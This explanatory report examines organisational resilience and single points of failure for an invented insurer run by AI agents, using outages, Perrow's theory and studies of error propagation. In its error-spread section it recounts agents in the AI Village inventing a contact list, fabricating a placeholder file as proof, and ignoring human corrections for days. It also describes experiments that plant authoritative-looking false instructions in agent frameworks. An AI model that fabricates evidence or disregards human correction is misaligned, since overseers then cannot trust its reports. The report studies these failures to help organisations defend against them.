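# Organisational resilience and single points of failure when organisations depend on AI agents

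## What do resilience, tight coupling and single point of failure mean?

Organisational resilience is an organisation's ability to keep its essential work going through a disruption, to recover, and to adapt to failures that nobody planned for. Much of the research on it comes from hospitals, space missions, power stations and air traffic control. The research is now relevant to ordinary offices too, because companies and public bodies have begun to hand work to AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools and take actions to pursue a task over many steps with little human direction. This can weaken an organisation because the people who used to do the work may slowly lose the ability to do it or check it, and because many tasks may fail at once if the agents depend closely on one another.

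The running example is an invented insurer that uses AI agents to handle claims. One agent reads incoming claims, including their photographs, invoices and police reports. A second decides the routine claims, a third pays them, and a fourth maintains the claims software that the other three run on. The firm once had a large claims department. It now has 20 people who can settle a claim by hand, and they spend most of their time on disputes and unusual claims.

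A system is an AI agent if it works in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes this loop as planning, acting, observing the outcome and repeating. By this definition, a system that finds that an invoice is missing, emails the customer for it and continues when the reply arrives is an agent, but a language model that summarises a claim once on request is not. An agent system is several agents together with the software, permissions and data that connect them. The connection can be as simple as a file that one agent writes and another reads.

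The insurer is somewhat ahead of common practice. Reid and colleagues consulted companies, including insurers, in mid-2026 and found that organisations had plenty of agents but rarely connected them on purpose. The market was young and changing quickly at the time.

### Reliability, robustness and resilience

A reliable system rarely fails, and a robust one withstands the shocks its designers expected. Resilience is a system's ability to cope when something goes wrong that nobody anticipated.

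Woods (2015), an engineer at Ohio State University, sorted the technical uses of "resilience" and found that some authors meant rebound after a disruption and others meant robustness. Woods prefers to define resilience by its opposite, brittleness. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, Woods (2016) describes a brittle system as one that performs well up to some boundary and then collapses quickly once events push it past. A system avoids this collapse if it can stretch, which means recognising that the usual plan no longer fits, finding other resources and changing priorities. Woods (2018) adds in *Resilience is a Verb* that a system must have this capacity before the disruption occurs.

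Britain's flight-planning computer was reliable and largely robust, but one day in 2023 it proved brittle. NATS, which controls most of the country's airspace, had run the system since October 2018. According to its *Major Incident Preliminary Report* (NATS, 2023), the system had processed over 15 million flight plans in that time without ever losing both the primary machine and the backup. The two machines stood in separate rooms with separate power supplies and data feeds, so a hardware fault in one would leave the other running.

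On 28 August 2023 the system received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The airline's route included a navigation point with the code DVL, for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The European flight-planning system had added further points, including Deauville in France, whose code is also DVL. When the British software searched for the point where the flight would leave UK airspace, it used the wrong DVL and calculated that the flight would leave before it entered. The primary machine went offline to avoid passing bad data to air traffic controllers. The backup took over, ran the same software on the same plan, and also went offline, about 20 seconds after the plan had arrived.

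Staff could still enter about 60 flight plans an hour by hand, compared with the roughly 800 the computer handled in a busy hour. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) put the total cost at between £75 million and £100 million, with over 700,000 passengers and others affected. It also found no safety incident that resulted directly from the failure. NATS was therefore resilient in keeping aircraft apart but not in keeping them on schedule, so anyone who calls an organisation resilient needs to specify which work they mean.

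During the recovery, a message queue delivered the same flight plan each time engineers reconnected the system, and the system stopped again. NATS's engineers knew the two pieces of software separately, but the manufacturer's engineers knew how they fitted together. By their own estimate, the manufacturer's engineers had a solution within 30 minutes of NATS's call, which came more than four hours after the failure. The knowledge existed beforehand, as Woods's account requires, but it was held outside the company, and calling the manufacturer was the last step in the escalation procedure.

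Woods thinks organisations habitually undervalue this capacity, because people who are good at catching small troubles make the work look easy. A manager looking at the insurer's old claims department would have seen people processing forms. The phone call to a garage that cleared up a strange invoice isn't in any process diagram. Woods's argument is based on case studies rather than measurement, and it is older than today's agents. Woods calls catching trouble a fundamentally human ability, which may turn out to be too strong, since Reid and colleagues mention a trial at Telstra, an Australian telecoms company, in which agents detect an unplanned outage and move critical applications to healthy hardware.

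### Single points of failure, with the arithmetic

A single point of failure is a part whose failure stops the whole system because nothing else can do its job in time. A substitute may exist but be too slow. British staff could do the flight-planning computer's job, but at less than a tenth of its speed, which for the airlines was little better than not doing it at all.

Some simple arithmetic gives a first estimate of what such parts cost. The availability of a part is the share of time it works:

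availability = time working ÷ (time working + time down)

Suppose the insurer needs four things in order to pay a claim: the AI model behind its agents, the claims database, the login service and the link to its bank. Each works 99.5% of the time, which means about 44 hours down in a year. If the payment needs all four, and they fail independently, their availabilities multiply:

0.995⁴ = 0.980, or 98.0%

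The firm is down for about 174 hours a year, which is more than a week. Each of its four parts is fairly reliable, but a failure in any one of them stops the firm.

Interchangeable parts work the other way. If either of two parts can do the job, the job stops only when both are down:

1 − 0.005² = 0.999975, or 99.9975%

This comes to about 13 minutes of downtime a year. But the formula assumes that the two parts fail independently. If they always fail together, the downtime is 44 hours, the same as with one part. The two flight-planning machines did fail together. Whether two AI models or two suppliers are less likely to do so has to be established from evidence, because the formula can't show it.

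The two formulas can be combined to estimate how much downtime backups would prevent. If the insurer buys a second, fully independent model and leaves the other three parts alone, downtime falls from 174 hours a year to about 131. If it duplicates all four parts, downtime falls to about 53 minutes. Each duplication saves roughly 43 hours, so a firm that duplicates only three of the four parts is still down for about 44 hours a year, nearly all of it caused by the remaining part.

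None of this measures resilience directly. Availability is the same whether the 174 lost hours come from a hundred outages of under two hours each, which a claims department can absorb by working late, or from one outage lasting a week. The calculation also treats a part as working whenever it produces output, so an agent that has been approving the wrong claims since March counts as 100% available.

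### Perrow's two dimensions

This arithmetic requires someone to list the parts and assume that they fail separately. Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, argued that some of the most dangerous accidents come from combinations of failures that nobody would have thought to list. He developed the idea after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in which more than half of the reactor core melted. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow (2001) says that four things failed. Three had failed before, and the fourth was a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled any one of these failures, but together they produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by following their training.

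Perrow sorts systems along two dimensions. One is interactive complexity, the potential for parts to affect each other in ways that people did not plan and cannot quickly understand. Perrow calls an assembly line linear because a breakdown in the middle has no unexpected effect on a breakdown near the end. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another is complex. Signs of complexity include components that serve several functions, feedback loops, and operators who learn the state of the system only indirectly.

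The other dimension is coupling. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another so quickly and directly that there is little time or slack to stop a failure spreading. The process cannot wait, its order cannot change, only one method reaches the goal, and spare people and supplies exist only where a designer put them. Dams and nuclear plants are both tightly coupled, but dams are linear and nuclear plants are complex. Post offices are linear and loosely coupled. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because someone else can teach if a lecturer is away, and a bad decision can usually wait or be reversed.

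(Writers on AI sometimes use a similar phrase for something else. "Strong coupling" in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) refers to agents so close and so alike that bad behaviour spreads faster among them. Agents can be alike and still have plenty of slack between them.)

Perrow argues that accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Every part of a system can fail, including its procedures and operators. Designers add safeguards against the failures they can foresee, but in a complex system small failures will sometimes combine in a way that no one foresaw. The safeguards then miss these failures or even contribute to them, as the new device at Three Mile Island did. If the system is also tightly coupled, the trouble spreads before anyone has worked out what it is. Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, though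 he thinks they are rare.

Systems that are both complex and tightly coupled are hard to manage because the two properties require opposite arrangements. Tight coupling requires fast decisions from the centre, where someone can see the whole system, while complexity requires decisions by the people nearest the problem, who may be the only ones able to make sense of it. Perrow saw no clear way to have both without a massive and inefficient redesign.

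Perrow's theory explains fewer accidents than its reputation suggests. Perrow himself says the Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and Exxon Valdez disasters were not accidents of this type, because people made large, avoidable mistakes. The theory is also hard to test, since a long run without an accident is consistent with accidents being inevitable but rare. The British flight-plan failure seems to fit the theory only partly. Four separate conditions had to coincide, as in the accidents Perrow describes. But NATS had specified that the software should handle duplicate codes, and the manufacturer's programmers missed the requirement, so the failure also looks like an ordinary preventable fault.

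### The high-reliability reply

In the 1980s researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that did dangerous work and seldom had disasters. For *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) observed flight operations on American aircraft carriers, which they considered the most extreme activity they had studied. No one on board can know every task that flying requires, so the work was divided among small units and task groups. The researchers had expected constant formal orders. The formal hierarchy was steep, but they were surprised by how flexibly the crew worked from day to day. This looks like a practical answer to Perrow's dilemma, because the same organisation used both central authority and local judgement, each when it was needed.

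Other studies in this tradition report that high-reliability organisations keep spare people and equipment, investigate near misses and treat small anomalies as symptoms of an underlying problem. Their leaders give safety the same priority as performance and get everyone to agree on this. As evidence of the carriers' safety record, Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* cites US Navy figures of 776 aircraft destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015. These are counts, not rates, and the Navy also introduced better flight decks and landing aids over those decades, so organisation explains only part of the fall.

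The most serious objection is that the Berkeley group studied the wrong systems. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) points out that air traffic control is safe because its designers removed the coupling. They divided the sky into sectors, limited what passes between them, and kept enough distance between aircraft for a controller to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay a landing or divert the plane. On this reading, the safe organisations are not complex and tightly coupled, and their record fits Perrow's theory fairly well.

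But Dulac and colleagues think Perrow is too pessimistic as well, because the only engineering remedy he takes seriously is redundancy, which adds complexity. Designers can also simplify a system or loosen its coupling, often without changing its basic function. I find nothing in either camp that contradicts this, and Perrow himself recommends decoupling.

### Where the insurer stands

Before it adopted agents, the insurer had linear processes and loose coupling, much like the motor-vehicle agencies that Perrow groups with the post office. Claims waited in a queue. If a handler was ill, a colleague took the file, and if a decision looked odd, a supervisor could hold the payment until Monday. One person's mistake mostly affected only the claims that person handled.

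The agents make the coupling much tighter. Reading, deciding and paying follow one another within minutes, always in the same order, and the only other way to settle a claim is to give it to one of the 20. Reid and colleagues warn that at such speeds a failure can spread through a system before a person can step in.

Complexity has risen for a different reason. Three agents passing a claim down a line would still form a fairly linear system, but the fourth agent changes the software all three run on, partly in response to faults in their work. This gives the firm both a shared component and a feedback loop. Staff also follow events through logs and dashboards, which are what Perrow calls indirect information.

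The insurer is still much less tightly coupled than a nuclear plant. It has no physical need to pay a claim within minutes, and it can often recover a payment made in error. Its coupling is tight because speed saves money and pleases customers, so the firm could quickly loosen it by holding payments overnight or by making the fourth agent's changes wait for a weekly release. The other source of slack, having staff settle claims themselves, is harder to restore because it depends on how many claims 20 people can settle in a day, and on whether they can still do it after years of leaving the routine ones to the agents.

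## Where are the single points of failure in an organisation run with AI agents?

To pay a claim, the insurer needs its AI model, claims database, login service and bank link. These all depend on other systems, some of which belong to companies with which the insurer has no contract. The insurer knows its own software fairly well but hardly anything about the data centres it runs on, so it makes sense to examine the data centres first.

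### From the data centre to the login screen

An AI model runs on specialised chips in a data centre, which the model's supplier may own or rent. When the building or its network fails, requests time out or return an error, and every agent that uses the models there stops at about the same time. On 26 and 27 March 2026, customers of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, got more errors than usual from two versions of Claude. An Anthropic engineer explained on Hacker News (2026), a forum for programmers, that a network fault in the company's cloud infrastructure had disrupted communication between parts of its system. Anthropic fixed the problem by moving the work to healthy machines, which its customers could not have done themselves.

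Cloud companies also depend on one another, in ways their customers rarely see. Tauschek's *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*, written for the advisory firm Info-Tech Research Group, describes a faulty update that stopped many Google Cloud services for about three hours in June 2025. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, then lost several services for nearly two and a half hours because one of its storage products relied on outside storage that failed in the same incident. A customer that had bought from both companies to protect itself against outages could have lost services from both.

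A model supplier's service can fail even when its data centres are working, because many of its products share the same software for logins, billing and sending each request to a free machine. OpenAI's June status notice, *ChatGPT failing to load or save* (2026), included conversations, login, search, file uploads, the agent feature and the connectors that link ChatGPT to a customer's other software among the affected parts. A firm might list these as six separate tools, even though one incident affected them all.

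One version of a model can fail while other versions keep working. The insurer's engineers wrote their agents' instructions for one version and tested them on it, so their agents depend on that version. According to IsDown's *AI Systems Status Report January 2026*, a compilation of suppliers' incident notices, one incident affecting Claude Opus 4.5 that month lasted over 30 hours. Because only the agents set to the failed version stop, the firm's engineers may mistake the failure for a bug of their own and spend the morning looking for it.

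A firm's agents often reach the supplier through a gateway, a piece of software that handles all the firm's requests to AI models. It holds the access keys, records the requests and limits spending. The login system determines what each agent may open. If either fails, the agents can't reach the model even though it is working, and the supplier's status page shows no fault. An expired key or reaching a spending cap has the same effect. Firms also normally use the gateway to redirect requests to another supplier, so if it breaks, they can lose both the usual model and the backup.

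### The parts the firm builds itself

Many agent systems have a coordinating agent that divides up the work and passes it to the others. At the insurer, the reading agent does part of this by sending routine claims to the deciding agent and unusual ones to the staff. If it stops, the other agents keep running but have nothing to do. The number of claims settled falls without a rise in errors, so a dashboard that counts only errors won't show the failure.

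The agents also share data: the claims database, a list of normal repair prices, and the notes one agent leaves for another. Everyone notices if the database becomes unreachable, but if the price list is a year out of date, the agents keep working and misjudge every repair in the same direction.

Suppose the insurer also has an automated checker that examines each payment before it leaves. If the checker breaks, the result depends on a setting that someone chose when they installed it. If it was set to block payments it can't verify, it will hold them all, and customers will soon complain. If it was set to let them through, it will approve everything, and from outside it will look just like a checker that has found nothing wrong.

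The last single point of failure on the list is an employee who knows something nobody else does. Perhaps only one of the insurer's 20 claims staff remembers why the agents must send invoices from certain garages to a human, or which other rules depend on that one. Work continues when this employee leaves, and the loss becomes apparent only months later, when something else breaks and nobody can tell whether the agents' odd decisions are mistakes or the result of an old rule. NATS had a similar problem in 2023, when the engineers who had the knowledge it lacked worked for the manufacturer.

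### The outages of 3 September 2026

On Thursday 3 September 2026, three of the largest AI suppliers had outages within a few hours of each other. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but it is unusual for all three to go down at once.

Anthropic's trouble began first, with a brief incident affecting Claude Sonnet 5 from 12:37 to 12:56 and a much larger one from about 13:26. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's status entries, lists seven versions affected by the larger incident: Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1, Mythos 5, Fable 5, Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6. By 15:25 only Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 were still failing, and the incident ended at 16:16. The larger incident affected the Claude website, the agent products Claude Code and Claude Cowork, and the API, which other companies' software uses to reach the models. Anthropic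 attributed it to an "infrastructure issue" and named no outside provider.

Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, went down at 13:30 for about three and a half hours. The outage affected its website, its phone apps, Grok on the social network X, and the API in two US regions.

According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI's problems began later, with a routing error that kept some users out of ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex from 14:43 to 15:17. OpenAI also logged a second incident with both products from 14:58 to 16:55, but gave no cause. All three suppliers therefore had open incidents at the same time for about an hour and a half, from 14:43 to 16:16. Some users also complained about Google's Gemini, but Google recorded no incident.

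SpaceXAI then published an apology to Grok's users and its "impacted compute partners", reproduced in Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). The company blamed an outage at its "Memphis compute center" but didn't name the partners or explain what had failed.

Anthropic is the customer most likely to have been affected. SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026), dated 6 May, announced that Anthropic would have access to Colossus 1, the older of SpaceXAI's two large computing sites in the Memphis area. According to Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, the company had agreed to use all of the site's capacity, over 220,000 chips. Two other customers are less likely to have noticed much. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reported that Reflection, a start-up,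 was renting part of Colossus 2, but it was still training its models. Google had signed a contract worth $920 million a month, but SpaceX had until 30 September to deliver the chips, according to The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026), so Google may not have been using any yet.

There is good circumstantial evidence that the Claude and Grok outages were linked. They began within minutes of each other, Anthropic rented a whole data centre from Grok's owner, SpaceXAI, in Memphis, where the fault occurred, and Anthropic itself referred to infrastructure. But Anthropic also runs Claude on Amazon's and Google's chips and has never said that Memphis was the cause, and SpaceXAI's apology didn't specify which of its sites had failed. No public evidence connects OpenAI to Memphis, and its routing error sounds like a separate fault. Some coverage blamed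 Microsoft's cloud region in the eastern United States, but Microsoft's incident history has no entry for that region on that day. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* concludes that nobody has demonstrated a shared failure.

Tauschek raises another possibility, that users and software moved from the failed services to the working ones and overloaded them. That would fit the order of events, since OpenAI failed more than an hour after the others, but OpenAI has not reported such an overload. At 15:00 that afternoon, the cause made no difference to a firm whose agents ran on Claude with ChatGPT as the backup. The cause does matter for planning, because a coincidence will seldom recur, while a shared data centre could soon fail again.

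### How often AI services are disrupted

The most quoted figures come from Downdetector, a website where people report that a service isn't working for them. Its owner, Ookla, analysed US reports from January 2025 to mid-April 2026. According to ICT Business' summary, *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*, four AI apps had a combined 51 high-disruption days in the first quarter of 2026, up from six in the same quarter of 2025. A high-disruption day is one on which a service received more than ten times its median daily number of reports.

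These are counts of complaints, so they rise with the number of users as well as the number of faults. For example, on 3 September Grok was down for three and a half hours and peaked at roughly 1,200 reports in the US, while ChatGPT had a shorter, partial failure and peaked at more than 35,000.

Most of the rise also came from one supplier. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 days, Gemini for seven, Microsoft's Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two. Claude had almost no reports in early 2025 because few people used it. If Ookla calculated each median over the whole period, those months would have lowered Claude's threshold and made its later days more likely to count as disrupted. ChatGPT's median fell from 2,157 reports a day in April 2025 to 1,166 a year later. The figures therefore support the claim that Claude was often disrupted over the winter while its use grew very fast, but they are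 weak evidence that AI services in general became eight times less reliable.

Suppliers publish their own availability figures, which they call uptime. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) put the Claude API at about 99.05% over the 90 days to late April, a loss of roughly 20 hours, and called this substandard for business software. By early September it had improved. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* collected these 90-day figures from the suppliers' status pages:

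| Service | Reported uptime | Hours lost in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 99.64% | about 8 |
| OpenAI's API | 99.94% | about 1 |
| Claude website | 99.4% | about 13 |
| Claude API | 99.5% | about 11 |

The 99.5% assumed for the insurer's model is realistic for one large supplier and pessimistic for another. But the suppliers decide what counts as downtime. OpenAI reported 100% uptime for Codex on 4 September, the day after an incident that it had recorded as affecting four Codex components.

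Incident notices give a much worse picture than uptime figures. IsDown's *AI Systems Status Report February 2026* counted 55 incidents at Anthropic that month, totalling 282 hours, and 23 at OpenAI, totalling 80 hours. February falls within the 90 days for which Anthropic reported only 20 lost hours. Both Anthropic figures can be right, because in most incidents only some requests fail or only one version is affected.

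Agents suffer more from partial failures than people do. Suppose that 2% of requests fail during a minor incident. Someone chatting with the model would barely notice, but an agent that needs 50 successful requests to settle a claim would get through without a failure only about a third of the time:

0.98⁵⁰ = 0.36, or 36%

If the software retries each failed request once, and the retries fail independently, the figure rises to 98%. The figure would be lower in a real incident, because failures come in clusters. Tauschek adds that a failed request may wipe out several minutes of an agent's work and leave a change half made. For the insurer, this could mean a claim is marked as paid when no payment was sent.

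The February totals also help in judging the events of 3 September. If each supplier's own incidents didn't overlap, Anthropic had an incident open for up to 42% of the month and OpenAI for up to 12%. By chance alone, both would have had one open at the same time for about 5% of the month, or some 34 hours. Two suppliers reporting trouble at once is therefore ordinary. Three large outages in one morning are much rarer, but the totals can't show how rare because they mix trivial faults with serious ones.

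### When the service works but the firm can't use it

An outage ends when the supplier repairs it. In a withdrawal, the customer loses access to the service, or to the old terms, even though the supplier's machines may be working normally. The mildest form is retirement, in which the supplier switches off an old model version, usually with notice, and the customer has to test its agents again on a newer one. This is a nuisance for a firm with four agents, but it could be a serious project for a firm with several hundred and nobody left who remembers what each was supposed to do.

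Providers can change usage limits and prices quickly. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) reported that Anthropic had struggled to meet developers' demand, which led to "aggressive rate caps" and a shift to charging by use. A rate cap restricts how much a customer may use in a given period. An agent that reaches the cap stops working, as it would in an outage, and this typically happens on the busiest days. Anthropic raised its limits in May, partly because a contract had given it the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, but that contract also made Claude depend on another company's facility.

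A government order can make a model unavailable overnight. On Friday 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most advanced models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic disables most advanced AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026), Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way round one of Fable's safeguards, which would let people use the model to find software vulnerabilities. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and the company responded by cutting off every customer's access to both models. It had released Fable widely only that week. MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, reported that Anthropic's other models remained available, so a customer whose agents still ran on an older version lost nothing.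 Both withdrawn models were back in service by 3 September, when Anthropic listed them among the models affected by an outage that day.

This was Anthropic's second conflict with Washington in 2026. An earlier dispute had put the company on a Pentagon blacklist, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described in June as still in force. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, carrying Reuters' reporting, said this earlier dispute was showing signs of easing in parts of the government. The blacklist concerned the government's own use of Anthropic's products, while the June order cut off two models for every customer, including firms that had no dealings with the government.

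A silent failure, in which the service keeps running but gives wrong answers, is harder to notice than an outage or a withdrawal. For example, a supplier's update might change how the model reads handwritten dates, so that the reading agent begins to place some accidents before the start of the policy. The insurer would receive no error message or official letter. Uptime figures don't count wrong answers as failures, so 99.5% is an upper limit on how often the service does what the insurer needs.

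### The November 2026 outages

Some outages have other causes even where AI is widely used. In November 2026 a series of large outages hit the United States within a week, and many people online blamed AI agents. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) collects the organisations' own explanations. Microsoft's email and office services failed on 11 November because of a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer. A network malfunction at the Federal Aviation Administration, which runs US air traffic control, stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours on 13 November. On 16 November a software bug at the bank JPMorgan Chase delayed customers' payments, including transactions involving other banks. The National Security Agency lost an internal classified network on 17 November during scheduled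 maintenance.

Microsoft said specifically that "AI / agents" had not caused its outage. Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, attributes the outages to routine work on live systems, including a router installation and a disaster-recovery test. These explanations come from the organisations themselves, and a company that sells AI has a reason to clear AI of blame, but nobody has published evidence against them.

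AI may have contributed indirectly to the outages. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, reports that organisations were hurrying to patch old software because AI models had become so good at finding flaws in it, and hurried patching causes outages. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, gave this explanation for the failure at the National Security Agency, which followed an alert about flaws in the programming language PHP that AI had helped to find. But Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that the outages were a decades-old kind of failure with no connection to AI-written code. It is also doubtful that there was a sudden wave of outages. Downdetector received nearly six million US reports in the seven days to 16 November, the most for any week in a year, but the preceding 30 days had three major outages, when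 five is typical.

The insurer's list needs to include its email provider and its bank, because a check of its AI suppliers alone would miss both. If its agents received claims by Microsoft email, they would have stopped on 11 November, when the email service went down along with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. If the insurer banked with Chase, its payments would have been late on 16 November.

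### Removing one item at a time

A firm can find most of its single points of failure with a simple method. It lists its essential work and how long each piece can wait, then lists everything that work depends on, including people, contracts and permissions. For each dependency, it asks which essential work would stop, and after how long, if that item alone were removed.

Suppose the insurer has promised to pay routine claims within five working days and to arrange emergency help, such as a hotel room after a house fire, within two hours. Part of its list might look like this:

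| Item removed | What stops | When a promise is broken | First sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | Automatic handling of all claims | Two hours for emergencies, five days for the rest, unless staff take over | Errors from every agent |
| Gateway | The same | The same | Errors, while the supplier reports no fault |
| Claims database | Automatic handling and work by hand | Two hours for emergencies, five days for the rest, and staff cannot take over | Agents and staff are both locked out |
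| Bank link | All payments | Two hours if a hotel wants payment in advance, otherwise five days | The bank rejects payments |
| Payment checker, set to let payments through | Nothing | Never, but wrong payments leave | None |
| Employee who knows the old rules | Nothing at first | At the next failure that needs that knowledge | None |

Priorities depend on how long each kind of work can wait. The outage of 3 September lasted about three hours, which would have broken the insurer's promise on emergencies but hardly affected its routine claims. The model is therefore a single point of failure for emergencies but not, in an outage of that length, for routine claims. A cheap remedy is to give emergencies a phone number that a person answers.

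Losing the database is more dangerous than losing the model, although people discuss it much less. The 20 staff can at least start on the most urgent claims without the model, but they can't see who is insured without the database. Losing the login system is similarly dangerous if both the staff and the agents use it. The most valuable part of the exercise is probably looking for components whose failure would disable both the usual method and its fallback.

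It helps to consider the loss of anything that several components depend on, as well as the loss of each component. Losing Claude or ChatGPT alone may look harmless if each is the backup for the other, but an outage in Memphis or at the login provider may disable several components at once. The insurer can't see most of these shared dependencies from outside, so it has to ask its suppliers, who may not tell it.

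The method also misses combinations, which were Perrow's main concern. A list of 12 items needs 12 removals, but it contains 66 pairs and 220 groups of three, more than anyone will work through. A reasonable compromise is to test the pairs that share a building, a supplier, a piece of software or a person. Tauschek recommends going beyond a paper exercise and switching off a supplier, a cloud region or a login service on a planned day. This finds dependencies that nobody had written down, but it can also cause an outage, as the disaster-recovery test on Goldstein's list did.

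Two rows of the insurer's table have "nothing" under what stops. To test parts like these, the firm has to imagine them running but wrong, rather than removed, and ask who would notice and how soon. If an error in the repair price list makes the agents underpay a garage, the garage will complain within days, but a garage that they overpay may never mention it.

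## How does one agent's error spread through the whole system?

Suppose the insurer's reading agent records a garage's invoice for £1,200 as £12,000. The deciding agent, which never opens the invoice, finds that the policy covers £12,000 and approves the claim. The paying agent then pays it. A supervisor who looks at the file later sees the same figure from three agents and may well take that as confirmation, although only the reading agent read the invoice and the other two copied its figure.

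An error spreads because each agent typically accepts what it receives as a valid starting point. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) contrasts this with a human colleague, who might question a dubious result before using it. The earlier a mistake occurs, the more of the later work depends on it. The paper cites a study by Barrak of a system with a planner, an executor and a critic, in which a flawed plan at the first step was the best single predictor of failure. The later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received.

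Agents that discuss a question can also lead each other to a wrong answer. Developers train language models to be agreeable, so an agent tends to move towards the answers the others give. Each agent that moves makes the majority look larger to the next one.

Reid and colleagues describe a real case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, referred to a contact list of 93 people that did not exist. When o3 asked a Claude agent to look up the list, the Claude agent created an empty file with a plausible name. Every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that the list was real. The agents searched for four days, although people kept telling them there was no list, and stopped only when a human intervened. Much of the damage came from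 a file in a shared folder, and the insurer's agents would pass on the £12,000 through such a file too.

### Two calculations

Small error rates add up over a long task. If a task has 100 steps, each step is right 99% of the time, and nobody catches any mistakes, the chance of finishing without an error is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37, or 37%

The insurer has only three agents in its line, but each may take dozens of steps to settle a claim. The chance of at least one error grows with the number of steps, just as the chance of a failed request grows with the number of requests during an outage, but the software can't retry a wrong answer that nobody has noticed.

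The 37% is pessimistic for most real systems, because some errors are harmless and others are detected. If a check at each step catches nine errors in ten, the error rate per step falls to 0.1%, and the chance of finishing without an undetected error rises to 90%. Checking therefore matters more than the number of steps, provided the checks are that good.

The other calculation is for agents that read one another's work. Suppose an agent has three neighbours that have all adopted the same false claim, and each has a 30% chance of persuading it. The agent escapes only if all three fail:

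1 − 0.7³ = 0.66, or 66%

With one misled neighbour the figure would be 30%, and with six, 88%. The formula treats the three attempts as independent. An agent that noticed all three neighbours got the claim from the same source would count them as one source, while an agent that took their agreement for a consensus might be even easier to persuade.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, use this formula to model how an error moves through a network of agents. They add a chance that an agent holding the error drops it in each round of work. In a network where every agent reads three others, a new error grows at first if three times the chance of persuasion exceeds the chance of dropping it. If each neighbour has a 30% chance of persuading an agent, agents would have to drop the error more than 90% of the time in each round to keep it from growing.

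### Chains, hubs and meshes

Xie and colleagues also tested real software, planting one error in each of six popular frameworks for building agent systems. The error was a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. They put it in the instructions of the agent that started the work, then counted how many agents relied on it as the work went on. In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up relying on it. The error still spread through the systems that included agents whose role was to review the work or assure its quality.

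The layout determined how the error spread. In a chain, where each agent passes its work to the next, the error advanced one agent at a time. In a hub layout, where one central agent gives work to the others, the error jumped to all of them once the central agent had adopted it. In a mesh, where agents broadcast to one another, the error had spread widely within three steps. In a model fitted to the results, each exposure had a 92% chance of making an agent adopt the error in the chain but only 37% in the mesh, where agents received the error from more sources.

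Where an error started mattered most in the hub layouts. An error planted in the central agent infected the whole system in both frameworks tested. An error planted in an outer agent had an infection rate of only 10% in one framework and 16% in the other, because it could spread only if the central agent accepted it.

The five complete failures out of six involved errors that carried authority, since an agent has good reason to trust its own instructions. When Xie and colleagues instead inserted a bare false claim into an ordinary message, it hardly ever reached the final output, except in one combination of framework and task, where it did so 47% of the time. When they presented the claim as company policy, it got through in 85% to 100% of runs in five frameworks and in roughly a third to a half of runs in the sixth. Agents therefore reject some errors and mainly pass on those that look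 official. They may also pass on a wrong figure from the insurer's claims database, because it looks as official as a correct one.

In the benchmark paper *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (November 2026) tested six kinds of agent system on questions that require facts from several documents. Putting a factual error into one agent's input lowered accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average, while putting it into the input that all the agents shared lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 points. With the shared error, accuracy in one mesh fell from 38% to 8%, but it fell only from 34% to 28% in a system that used the same model and had agents revise their work after feedback.

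This suggests that an error in the insurer's list of normal repair prices would do more harm than one misread invoice, because the list affects every decision. The experiments used open Qwen models, which are weaker than the best commercial ones, so the exact losses may differ with other models. Shared errors would probably still do more harm than local ones, since an agent can't correct another agent's mistake by consulting a source that contains the same mistake.

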